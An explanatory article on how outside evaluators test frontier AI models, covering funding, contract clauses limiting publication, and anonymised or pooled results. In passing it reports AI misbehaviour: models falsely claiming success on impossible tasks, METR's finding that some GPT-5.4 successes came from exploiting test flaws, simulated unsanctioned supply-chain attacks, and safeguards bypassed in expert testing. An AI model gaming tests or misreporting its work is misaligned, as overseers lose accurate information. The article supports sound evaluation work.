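# Unnamed developers and confidential evidence in third-party AI safety evaluations

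## Who tests AI models from outside, and what it means to verify their results

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or reviews its safety practices. Developers, the companies that build the models, also run their own tests before release. Outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or computer intrusion, and have less to gain from a good result.

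Third-party testing of AI models is new and mostly voluntary. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document in September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". No law requires them to do so, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it to large developers. Evaluators and developers therefore settle most terms by contract, including how long the evaluator has, what it may see and what it may publish. Some findings then reach the public without the model's name, others without the evidence, and some are never published.

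### From access to report

A Redwood Research staff member who posts on the forum LessWrong as Buck divides evaluators' work into fact generation and evidence analysis. Fact generation means running a test on a model and reporting what happened. Evidence analysis means reading what the developer has already collected and judging whether it supports the developer's conclusion. The two need different skills, and Buck doubts that one organisation should do both.

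*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the fullest inside account of third-party testing. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote it before changing its name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Before the developer gives them access to the model, staff design the experiments, agree the scoring rules and draft the report, including the kinds of headline claims they expect to make, because there will be no time for this later. The institute wants access to both the version meant for release and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do.

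Testing is done in tiers, starting with automated question sets, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If these turn up something worrying, specialists spend another week or two trying to draw out the model's abilities by hand. In the most worrying cases, the institute adds full expert attacks and trials with human volunteers, which can take several weeks. The evaluator reports to the developer before launch. The developer usually mentions the results in its system card, the document it issues with a new model, but often gives little detail about the methods. Some evaluators also publish a full report on their own websites.

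In practice, evaluators can have little time to test a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, then received only four business days (six, counting the weekend). NPR took these details from a disclosure that SecureBio made under AEF-1, a checklist of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to the checklist, such work often needs at least 20 business days. The AI Security Institute considers four days enough for automated tests and very little else. The case does not seem unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

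### Companies, nonprofits and a government institute

Commercial evaluators sell testing or advice, often to the developers whose models they test. Irregular, an Israeli company called Pattern Labs until 2025, runs simulated cyberattacks with frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in investment led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and annual revenue in the millions. According to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*, the company has contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic and also works for governments.

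Faculty, a British firm that Marc Warner co-founded in 2014, was already advising OpenAI and other developers on safety when the consulting company Accenture agreed to buy it, according to Tech.eu's *UK AI firm Faculty to be acquired by consulting giant Accenture* (2026). It now operates as Accenture's specialist AI business and leads Accenture's evaluation work inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts the expected investment at $1 billion or more from each company over five years. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers, and NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest.

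Two smaller outside testers are Vals AI, a company that scores models on professional tasks such as legal and financial work, and Goodfire, which analyses models while they are still in training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's work with OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against the people who run them, left its nonprofit sponsor in January 2026 and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. It is still often listed as a nonprofit. Apollo Research (2026) named several seed investors and said it would build products for monitoring AI agents, first for companies at the frontier of building or using them. Philanthropy still pays for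 part of its research and governance. Apollo may therefore sell software to companies whose models it evaluates. It has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of its funders and have a mandate to put the mission first.

Among the nonprofits, METR measures what AI agents can do unsupervised and whether their developers could lose control of them. Donations pay for nearly all of this work. METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. Transluce, a charity under US tax law, does accept donations from AI company employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025, 6% of its revenue came from the personal wealth of OpenAI employees and 32% from that of Anthropic employees,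 all as unrestricted gifts, and none came from the companies themselves. The policy allows paid evaluations if Transluce discloses them, though Transluce had carried out none when it last updated the policy.

The AI Security Institute has government backing and does not need customers. It is also listed among METR's funders, so government and nonprofit evaluators are not fully separate.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, does not think a nonprofit's legal form makes it independent. He finds the same people moving between the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the network of twelve organisations behind AEF-1, the developers, and the charities that fund AI safety work. For example, a METR board member was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people who know enough to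 do this work will have crossed paths with the people they assess. Both can be right, because overlapping careers do not make a finding false but are a reason to ask about evaluators' professional ties as well as their fees.

### Five questions about a published finding

Verifiability is how fully someone other than the evaluator or the developer can check whether a published finding is true. It involves five questions, and a report can do well on one and badly on another.

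1. Can a reader identify the model? The product name is only the start. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also asks evaluators to state the reasoning setting, the safeguards, the tools and the "harness", the software around a model that lets it use those tools and keep track of a long task.

2. Can a reader repeat the test? That takes the tasks, the scoring rules and the budget. In a set of cyber tests by the AI Security Institute that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Someone who repeats a test with the wrong budget can miss the original figure by a long way without either side having made a mistake.

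3. Can a reader inspect the evidence? Usually this means the transcripts of what the model did. METR's test of GPT-5.4 at first suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People then read through the runs, found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Nobody could have worked that out from the headline number.

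4. Can a reader learn which results the evaluator left out? A plan published in advance would answer this, and so, more cheaply, would a plain count of the tests run and the models tested.

5. Can a reader learn who paid? "Paid" has to cover free model access, investors and donors as well as fees. NPR quotes METR's own admission that free access and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

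An invented example shows how the answers come apart. Suppose a firm called Northgate Testing publishes this:

> We gave a frontier model from a major developer 60 impossible office tasks. In 11, it told the user it had succeeded. The tasks, the scoring rules, our settings and all 60 transcripts, minus identifying details, are in the appendix. The Harrow Trust, a charity with no ties to AI companies, paid for the work.

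Readers of Northgate's report can open the transcripts and count the false claims, and they might well dispute two of the eleven. They can also run the 60 tasks on any model on the market, and they know who paid. But the report does not identify the model, and finding a public model that also makes false claims in 18% of runs would be only weak evidence that it is the same one. Readers also cannot tell whether Northgate tried the tasks on five other models that behaved perfectly, or ran four other tests on this one and dropped them. The report would read the same if Northgate had practiced selective disclosure, which means publishing only some results, chosen by how they came out.

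The same report could instead name the model and its developer, keep the figure of 11 in 60, and drop the appendix and the line about the charity. Newspapers would much prefer this version. It would pass on identity, at least for the product name, and fail on everything else. Naming the model has a value that the transcripts lack, because the developer can contradict the claim and rival testers know which model to test. On the day of publication, though, a careful reader would have less basis for judging the claim than with the original version.

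A finding that passed all five would not necessarily be important, because verifiability concerns only whether something happened as reported. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to know whether results hold outside the particular settings of a test.

### Anonymity, confidentiality and non-publication

People use "confidential" for three situations. The evaluator may publish a finding but leave out a name (anonymity), publish a finding but withhold the evidence (confidentiality), or publish no report (non-publication).

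Northgate's first version does not name the developer but is otherwise fully open. METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk names the company, but its conclusions rest partly on material that outsiders cannot see. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean the term as an insult. He applies it when a conclusion relies on facts that the report does not state, such as a verdict that things look fine based on private information. It does not cover a plain factual claim that readers have to take on trust. He also separates the developer's secrets from the evaluator's, which tells readers whom to ask for more information. The hidden material in the sabotage review belongs to Anthropic, while he classes the hidden material in METR's and the AI Security Institute's tests for dangerous capabilities as the evaluator's own.

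Non-publication is the hardest to notice, because outsiders can't distinguish a test with unpublished results from a test that nobody ran. An evaluator can at least disclose that some results will be missing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, says in advance that the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

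Using a code name during testing is different from leaving a model unnamed in the published report. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the unreleased model by a code name. The AI Security Institute uses one code name for each main company and another for each testing exercise. These practices prevent leaks during the work, but the final report may still name the model, and METR's public list of assessments names many models.

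Anonymity, confidentiality and non-publication each limit what readers can learn about an evaluation. When the developer is anonymous, readers cannot tell whose model was tested, and often cannot tell who paid for the test, because an evaluator hired by the developer cannot name its client without identifying the model. Confidentiality makes it harder to repeat the test and inspect the evidence. When results are withheld without announcement, readers cannot tell what is missing.

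### Why evaluators and developers keep things back

Some of the reasons are good, and they do not all justify the same silence.

Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for withholding evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as examples of what the company will not make public. Anthropic is wary even of showing evaluators the architecture of its models because, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains, the evaluators may also work for other companies. Protecting trade secrets can justify cutting a paragraph about training methods, but it is a poor reason to hide a test score, because a competitor would learn little from the score about how to build a model.

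Before a model launches, an evaluator has a reason to withhold the developer's name, because revealing whose model it is testing would also reveal something about that developer's schedule. That reason no longer applies after launch, so an evaluator that still withholds the name needs another one.

Hazardous details are different because they can stay dangerous for years. If a report explains how to remove a model's safeguards, readers can use it to do so. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce follows a custom from computer security. When malicious people could soon exploit a flaw and the developer can fix it, Transluce warns the developer before it tells the public. The policy treats most problems with a model's behaviour as a separate category. The danger of hazardous details comes from the method they describe, so it is seldom a reason to leave out the developer's name.

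Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. Once tasks or answers are public, they can end up in training data, and later models may score well from memory. OpenAI therefore advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks where they can. The AI Security Institute asks developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, and does not want to reveal its full method even to them. This secrecy prevents anyone else from repeating the test exactly. An evaluator can partly make up for this by describing the kinds of task it uses and publishing a few that it no longer uses.

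The remaining argument, from access, is the broadest and the hardest to check. Developers can refuse to give evaluators access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on Apollo's board, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Buck points out that developers have more to lose by sharing private information if a report makes it easy to rank them against each other, so an evaluator that mainly wants to know how large the overall risk is may do better to avoid comparisons. An evaluator that wants to put pressure on developers should make them easy to compare.

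But this argument can excuse any omission, and the people making it depend on the goodwill they describe. One commenter on Buck's post brought up the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which the commenter said kept quiet about Enron to avoid losing a big client. Buck agreed that the tension is "pretty concerning", but noted that Redwood could survive without official ties to developers.

Some outside testing needs nobody's permission. METR labels each assessment on its list either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The three labeled "No company involvement" all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose developers let anyone download them.

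## What the contracts let an evaluator publish

An evaluator needs a contract with the developer to test an unreleased model, and most of these contracts are secret. The fullest public source for their wording is the appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which reproduces three excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers.

OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they don't seem to come from a single document. Two refer to the evaluator as the "Supplier". The other refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" and has its own term for secret information. The more generous exceptions are in the researcher wording, so an evaluator that signs the supplier wording can't assume it has them.

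### OpenAI's clauses

Under the supplier wording, confidential information includes anything the evaluator learns on the job about OpenAI's business, products, customers, technology or research. It also includes the terms of the agreement and the evaluator's "work product". The excerpts don't define "work product", but the term would normally cover test results, transcripts and reports. An evaluator's findings are therefore confidential by default. The evaluator also needs OpenAI's consent to tell readers which clause kept it from publishing them, unless OpenAI has already made that clause public.

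The usual exceptions apply to information that is already public, that the evaluator can show it already had, or that it rightfully received from someone else. They should cover test questions the evaluator wrote before signing.

OpenAI lets evaluators use their work product for research, academic publication and education. In some agreements the evaluator "retains" this right, while in others OpenAI "licenses back" the right, which implies that OpenAI owns the work. In both cases, the use must be non-commercial and must not disclose confidential information without prior written permission, and the evaluator must submit the text for written approval before publishing.

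The ban on commercial use is easy for a university or a charity to respect, but harder for a commercial evaluator, which may publish a technical paper partly to attract clients and then reuse its charts in a sales presentation. OpenAI's excerpts do not define the boundary between research and marketing. Being a company does not rule out publication, since OpenAI lists Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 among the reports published after OpenAI reviewed them.

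Requiring written approval gives OpenAI the most control. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit the grounds for refusal or set a deadline for answering. In practice the review can be light. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had cut from its public report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of the cuts affected the report's conclusions or tone. Readers cannot check this, but they know from his list what kind of material is missing.

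The approval clause would still apply if an evaluator left out OpenAI's name. The supplier wording makes all outputs of unreleased models confidential, whether or not a reader could tell whose model produced them.

The researcher wording adds two limits to the duty of secrecy. First, the duty ends two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. OpenAI does not say in the excerpt who decides what qualifies as a trade secret, though a test score seems unlikely to. Second, a researcher may include results in a noncommercial research publication without approval, but only if they come from a model version that OpenAI has made generally available.

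An evaluator may also disclose what a law or court requires, but it has to try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

### One finding, before and after release

Suppose Northgate Testing, the invented firm from the previous section, signs a contract with the researcher wording. On March 1, OpenAI gives it a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that is still in training. Northgate runs its 60 impossible office tasks, and the model falsely claims success in 11. OpenAI trains the model further and releases it on April 1. A week later, Northgate runs the same tasks on the released model and counts 9 false claims.

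| Date | The 11 false claims by the checkpoint | The 9 false claims by the released model |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Northgate needs written approval | No result yet |
| April 1 | Northgate still needs approval, because OpenAI released a different version | No result yet |
| April 8 | Northgate still needs approval | Northgate may publish in a noncommercial paper without approval |
| March 1, two years later | Northgate may probably publish, unless the result is a trade secret | Northgate may publish |

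On April 8, Northgate can write that the released model made false claims in 9 of 60 tasks, but not that the figure was 11 before release, because that would disclose the checkpoint's result. Readers may want to know about this change most of all, because it bears on whether OpenAI fixed a problem it had been told about. The same restriction would apply if the figure had risen from 11 to 25.

If OpenAI had released the March checkpoint unchanged, Northgate could have published the 11 on April 1, but it would have needed OpenAI to confirm that the two versions were the same. One evaluator could easily hold results from both early and final versions of a model. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety.

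The supplier wording would leave Northgate worse off. Once OpenAI releases a model, its outputs no longer count as confidential outputs of a "non-public model". But Northgate's work product remains confidential for a separate reason, and Northgate still needs written approval to publish it. Northgate could argue that a test it ran in April on an ordinary paid account, outside the contracted job, is not work product, but an explicit exclusion in the contract would be safer.

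Even the two-year limit is somewhat unclear. It runs from the date of "disclosure", but OpenAI never disclosed the 11 false claims to Northgate, which found them itself. The table counts from the date OpenAI gives access to the checkpoint, an assumption that a lawyer might dispute. Whichever date applies, OpenAI will probably have replaced the model by the time the period ends.

### How other developers compared in 2025

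The Future of Life Institute's comparison, an indicator from November 2025, covers eight developers and draws partly on their own answers to a survey.

| Developer | What evaluators could publish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | After release, results of independent tests on the public model, without approval. Results from before release needed review and approval |
| Anthropic | Their own reports, after company review and possible redaction |
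| xAI | Their own reports, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Their own reports without approval, once the model was out |
| Google DeepMind | No publication right listed. Google's staff wrote up the results internally |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No external testing mentioned |

On paper, the Chinese developer Z.ai gave evaluators the most freedom to publish. But the only outside tester it named is an academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and a right to publish does little for readers if the tester doesn't want to use it. The blank entries for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not mean those companies forbid publication, and anyone can test a downloadable model without a contract.

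"Possible redaction" could cover anything from cutting a sentence about training data to cutting the main result. The institute's comparison also records that OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards include about an outside test, although it first shows the evaluator its summary to check the facts. The evaluator's own report, where there is one, is therefore a better source than the system card.

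### Promises and negotiations in autumn 2026

The contract terms became a public issue when developers began to promise embedded evaluation, in which an outside evaluator's staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving such a team "ongoing, employee-like access". He also said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

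In October, Reuters reported that the private talks had gone differently. Its account, which The Indian Express carried, relies mainly on two people familiar with the discussions, who declined to be named. They said that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two sources said the companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

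Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. It said it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

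OpenAI's reply seems to conflict with its published contracts, which require evaluators to submit work for "review and approval in writing" before any publication. OpenAI may have changed its terms since 2025, may want different terms for embedded evaluators, or may mean only that it does not rewrite reports line by line. Reuters saw a contract already in use that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, but it did not say whose contract it was.

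Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced terms closer to Amodei's promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.
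- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and evaluators can challenge these in public.
- In the third tier, evaluators have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. Only METR is in this tier, with a team of six.

Anthropic's only power over METR's reports is to require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. In return, the six METR staff members accept binding agreements and keep their work from the rest of METR. Clubic reports that this includes colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

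Anthropic has therefore kept its promise for METR, but not for everyone who tests its models. It could answer that Amodei's commitment was about embedded teams, and that SecureBio is not yet one. That defence is harder to make for Accenture, because Anthropic presented that partnership as a step towards the same commitment. Yet according to CNA, Anthropic says its partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. If that still holds for Accenture, which Anthropic pays, then Accenture is less free to publish than METR, which Anthropic does not pay.

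An evaluator may also be free to publish its conclusion but not the evidence for it. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR did this work under a separate arrangement from the embedded one. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", and also wrote, "We redacted a lot". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers accelerate too.

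Amodei has since proposed putting embedded evaluators into law, as one of five elements of the legislation he outlines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### Who pays

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with direct payment, free use of its models, or both. It says that some decline the offer and that "No payment is ever contingent on the results". Google DeepMind also pays outside testers for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute.

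METR is among the evaluators that decline payment. It can afford to. METR's blog reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic had a chance to review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. In OpenAI's excerpts, the developer has final approval instead.

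Critics still question METR's independence even though it refuses fees. Some, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Besides free model access, METR has accepted computing credits from AI companies for its research, according to a statement on its website quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

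Anthropic chose to pay Accenture directly. It said publicly that it did so because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". It also acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic's later criteria were that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

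The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for about 30,000 Accenture staff. They also planned to sell joint products to banks, health companies and public bodies, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, which described the deal's value to Anthropic as distribution. A Faculty report that damaged Anthropic could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. In an open letter, evaluators and researchers ask that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the developer.

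Hiring Accenture to evaluate a rival developer might not avoid the problem. Accenture has a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will evaluate other developers too. Working for several developers might make Accenture less dependent on any one of them, but it would also give the firm a commercial interest in how several of the models it evaluates are received.

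### How money and access could shape a report

A fee can influence a report even if no one changes the numbers. An evaluator that hopes for another contract might choose easier tests, put a reassuring result first or describe a serious failure as a rare case. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results is useful, but it does not guarantee that a critical evaluator will be hired again.

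A developer can also get mild reports without pressuring anyone, by choosing evaluators who are already lenient. Critics raised this problem when a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026. According to the Russian outlet iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), the draft would have let developers pay their evaluators and would have set no common licensing standards for evaluators. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal work, then promised proposals to stop developers from picking the least strict auditor.

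These arguments are about incentives. The objections to Accenture's role are not based on any example of Accenture softening a report, and the arrangement is still new. Measuring the effect of fees would require paid and unpaid evaluators to run the same tests on the same version of a model, under contracts that let both publish whatever they found.

The evidence that access influences evaluators is better, because METR and Redwood Research have described the pressure in their own work. According to Reuters, they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents shaped their judgment calls when they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face break-in. They stood by their findings. Their account shows that concern about future access can affect what a report includes, even when the evaluators take no fee, though it doesn't show that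 the report was wrong.

### What to settle before signing

The published terms leave gaps that an evaluator can try to close while it still has the option of walking away. It should ask for:

- written confirmation, at launch, of whether the version it tested is the version the developer released, and permission to publish comparisons between the two
- a short, closed list of what the developer may redact, like the one METR has with Anthropic, instead of approval over the whole text
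- if the developer insists on approval, a deadline for its answer, and grounds for refusal that cover only secrecy and factual errors
- permission to tell readers that the developer reviewed the report, what kind of material it removed and whether the evaluator agreed
- a date on which its own results stop being confidential, counted from the day of the test, and a way to settle disputes over trade secrets
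- a definition of "noncommercial" that makes clear whether a company can cite the finding on its website or in a bid for other work
- a fallback if the developer refuses publication, such as the right to publish the result without the developer's name or as part of a pooled figure covering several models
- payment that does not depend on approval of the report, and permission to disclose the fee, any free access and any other business with the developer
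- clear limits on any ban on working for rival developers, which could cost a small evaluator much of its income

A small evaluator is unlikely to get all of these permissions from a developer that can use another evaluator. If it has to choose, it should probably insist on permission to describe the restrictions. Readers can allow for a gap they know about, and an evaluator that can report a developer's refusal has some leverage the next time it asks to publish.

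## Ways of leaving the developer, the evaluator or the funder unnamed

An evaluator that can't name a developer can still publish by giving each model a code name, reporting one figure for a group of models, or saying only that the model came from "a frontier developer". A report can also leave out who did the testing or who paid for it, even when it names the model.

### Code names for each model

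The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first technical post on test results in May 2024. The post used the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow for the five publicly available large language models AISI had tested. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers did not know the models' names or whether the institute had access to the latest versions.

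A code name lets readers see how the same model did on different tests. The table lists what AISI reports in its text for each colour code name. The software tasks would take a human expert less than an hour.

| Model | Chemistry and biology questions | Short software tasks | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | About level with human experts, and ahead of them on one topic | Completed 20–40% | Complied under simple attacks |
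| Blue | About level with human experts | Completed 20–40% | Complied under simple attacks |
| Green | Slightly weaker than human experts | Completed under 10% | Complied under simple attacks, and with up to 28% of one set of requests without any attack |
| Red | About level with human experts | No result | Complied under simple attacks |
| Yellow | More partial or incomplete answers than human experts | No result | No result |

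Green did worst on the software tasks and stood out for complying with harmful requests when nobody was attacking it. A business that had built a product on Green would have wanted to know this, but could not tell that Green was its model.

Readers also had no way to resolve the post's gaps and contradictions. AISI says that it gave some problems only to the most capable models, but doesn't say whether this is why Red and Yellow have no software results. The post says in one place that Green took the long software tasks and in another that it did not. Five months later, AISI wrote that it had reported results for four models, although the post covered five. These may be slips, but if AISI had named the models, an outsider could have asked the developers or rerun the public part of the tests.

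The code names prevented a public ranking of the developers, but AISI gave each developer the detailed results for its own model. AISI didn't explain in its post why it withheld the names. The reason can't have been to protect a launch date, since all five models were already out.

The weakness of the grading method would have been a better reason to use code names. AISI used a language model to grade the answers, and this grader often disagreed with human experts about which answers were partly right. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the grader and the humans scored 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the humans. Yellow's poor result in chemistry and biology rested largely on partial marks. If AISI had named Yellow, it would have publicly given a product a low score based largely on the distinction that its grader handled worst. Code names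 are reasonable for a first trial of a new test, as long as the evaluator plans to name models once the method is established.

AISI began naming models soon afterwards. In November 2024 it published a joint evaluation with its American counterpart of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a month later one of OpenAI's o1. In 2026 it published evaluations that named Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. It also named models in unflattering reports, such as a September 2026 post whose title states that GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations.

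The institute still leaves some models unnamed. Its summary of a 2026 comparison names two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but describes the models they were compared with only as "frontier closed models".

### Pooled results

A pooled result hides more, because readers can no longer follow any single model. The public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, is an early example. In August 2023, eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, let visitors try to make their chatbots break the rules. Visitors didn't know which company's model they were using. Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, reported in 2024 that 2,244 people had taken part and that they had succeeded in about 15.5% of more than 17,000 conversations.

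Readers knew which companies had entered, but not how each had done. If each model had the same number of conversations, an overall failure rate of 15.5% could mean that all eight models failed at about that rate, or that one failed in 60% of its conversations and the other seven in about 9%. The first would point to a weakness of chatbots in general, and the second to a problem at one company.

Pooling results across models protects the company with the worst model but hurts the one with the best, which gets no credit for its work and comes under suspicion with the others. It suits a question about the technology as a whole, such as whether members of the public can get chatbots to misbehave in a short session. A company may also be more willing to enter its model in a public contest if the published results can't show it in last place.

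AISI again left models and companies unnamed in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing, which draws on work with more than 30 systems. Until then, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency as one reason for publishing, but AISI writes in the report's appendix, "We do not label specific models or companies."

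Many of the report's charts use a "best-so-far" line, which shows the highest score that any model had reached by each date. If four models came out in turn and scored 20%, 35%, 30% and 50%, the line would show 20%, 35%, 35% and 50%, and the third model's score would not appear. This works well for showing how fast the most capable models are improving. For instance, on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. A reader can use that figure without knowing which company's model achieved it.

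Putting product names beside the scores in these charts could also have misled people about the products they were using. AISI places each model at the date of its first release, but sometimes tested a later version. In some cases it had access before release, or to a version with different safeguards from the public one.

Anonymity is a far bigger problem for readers in the report's chapter on safeguards. AISI compares two leading systems, released six months apart, by how long an expert needed to find a reliable way around their protections against biological misuse. One took 10 minutes and the other more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI adds that even very recent systems differ widely, usually because of how much effort the company has put into its defences and which systems it has chosen to protect most strongly. A business can see from this that its choice of model matters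 a great deal, but it can't tell which model to choose because the systems are unnamed.

AISI says it left out the names because it wants to show trends rather than compare developers. That reason suits the capability charts better than it suits a direct comparison of two systems. A stronger reason would be that naming the weaker system would show attackers which one to target first, but this would justify withholding the name only while the developer improved its defences. AISI could also have published the range for all the systems it tested, so that readers would know whether the 10-minute case was typical.

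### "A frontier developer", with no further detail

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also contains a result from one model, which it calls "a leading AI model". AISI improved this model's scaffolding, or harness, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The better scaffolding also needed about 13% as many tokens to reach similar performance. Leaving out the model's name does little harm here, because the finding is about scaffolding and other evaluators can try the same thing on other models.

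Leaving the developer unnamed does more harm when the finding is about the model itself. If the invented firm Northgate Testing followed its report on false claims of success a year later with one about another failure by "a frontier model from a major developer", readers couldn't tell whether both reports were about the same model. Using the same code name in both reports would solve this, but each result published under it would make the model easier to identify.

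Database researchers have left products unnamed for decades. In 1983, David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a benchmark that compared database products by name. Oracle's did badly, and the company then added a licence term barring customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other vendors adopted similar terms, now known as DeWitt clauses. Researchers who test these products often call them "DBMS-X" (DBMS is short for database management system).

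DeWitt himself co-wrote the best-known DBMS-X paper, *A Comparison of Approaches to Large-Scale Data Analysis* (Pavlo et al., 2009). It compared two named systems, Hadoop and Vertica, with DBMS-X, which it described only as the product of a major vendor. Averaged over five tasks on 100 machines, DBMS-X was 3.2 times faster than Hadoop, and Vertica was 2.3 times faster than DBMS-X. Another co-author, Michael Stonebraker, had co-founded Vertica. The vendor of DBMS-X couldn't complain in public that the researchers had set up its product badly without revealing which product it was. Readers could still learn something about the two types of system, the paper's main subject, but customers considering the unnamed product couldn't tell that the results applied to it.

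DeWitt clauses go further than some AI contracts, because they bind ordinary customers and cover products already on sale. OpenAI's wording for researchers, by contrast, lets them publish noncommercial results on released models without approval. In 2021 the database company Databricks dropped its DeWitt clause and, to avoid a disadvantage, required any competitor that tests its product to allow tests in return.

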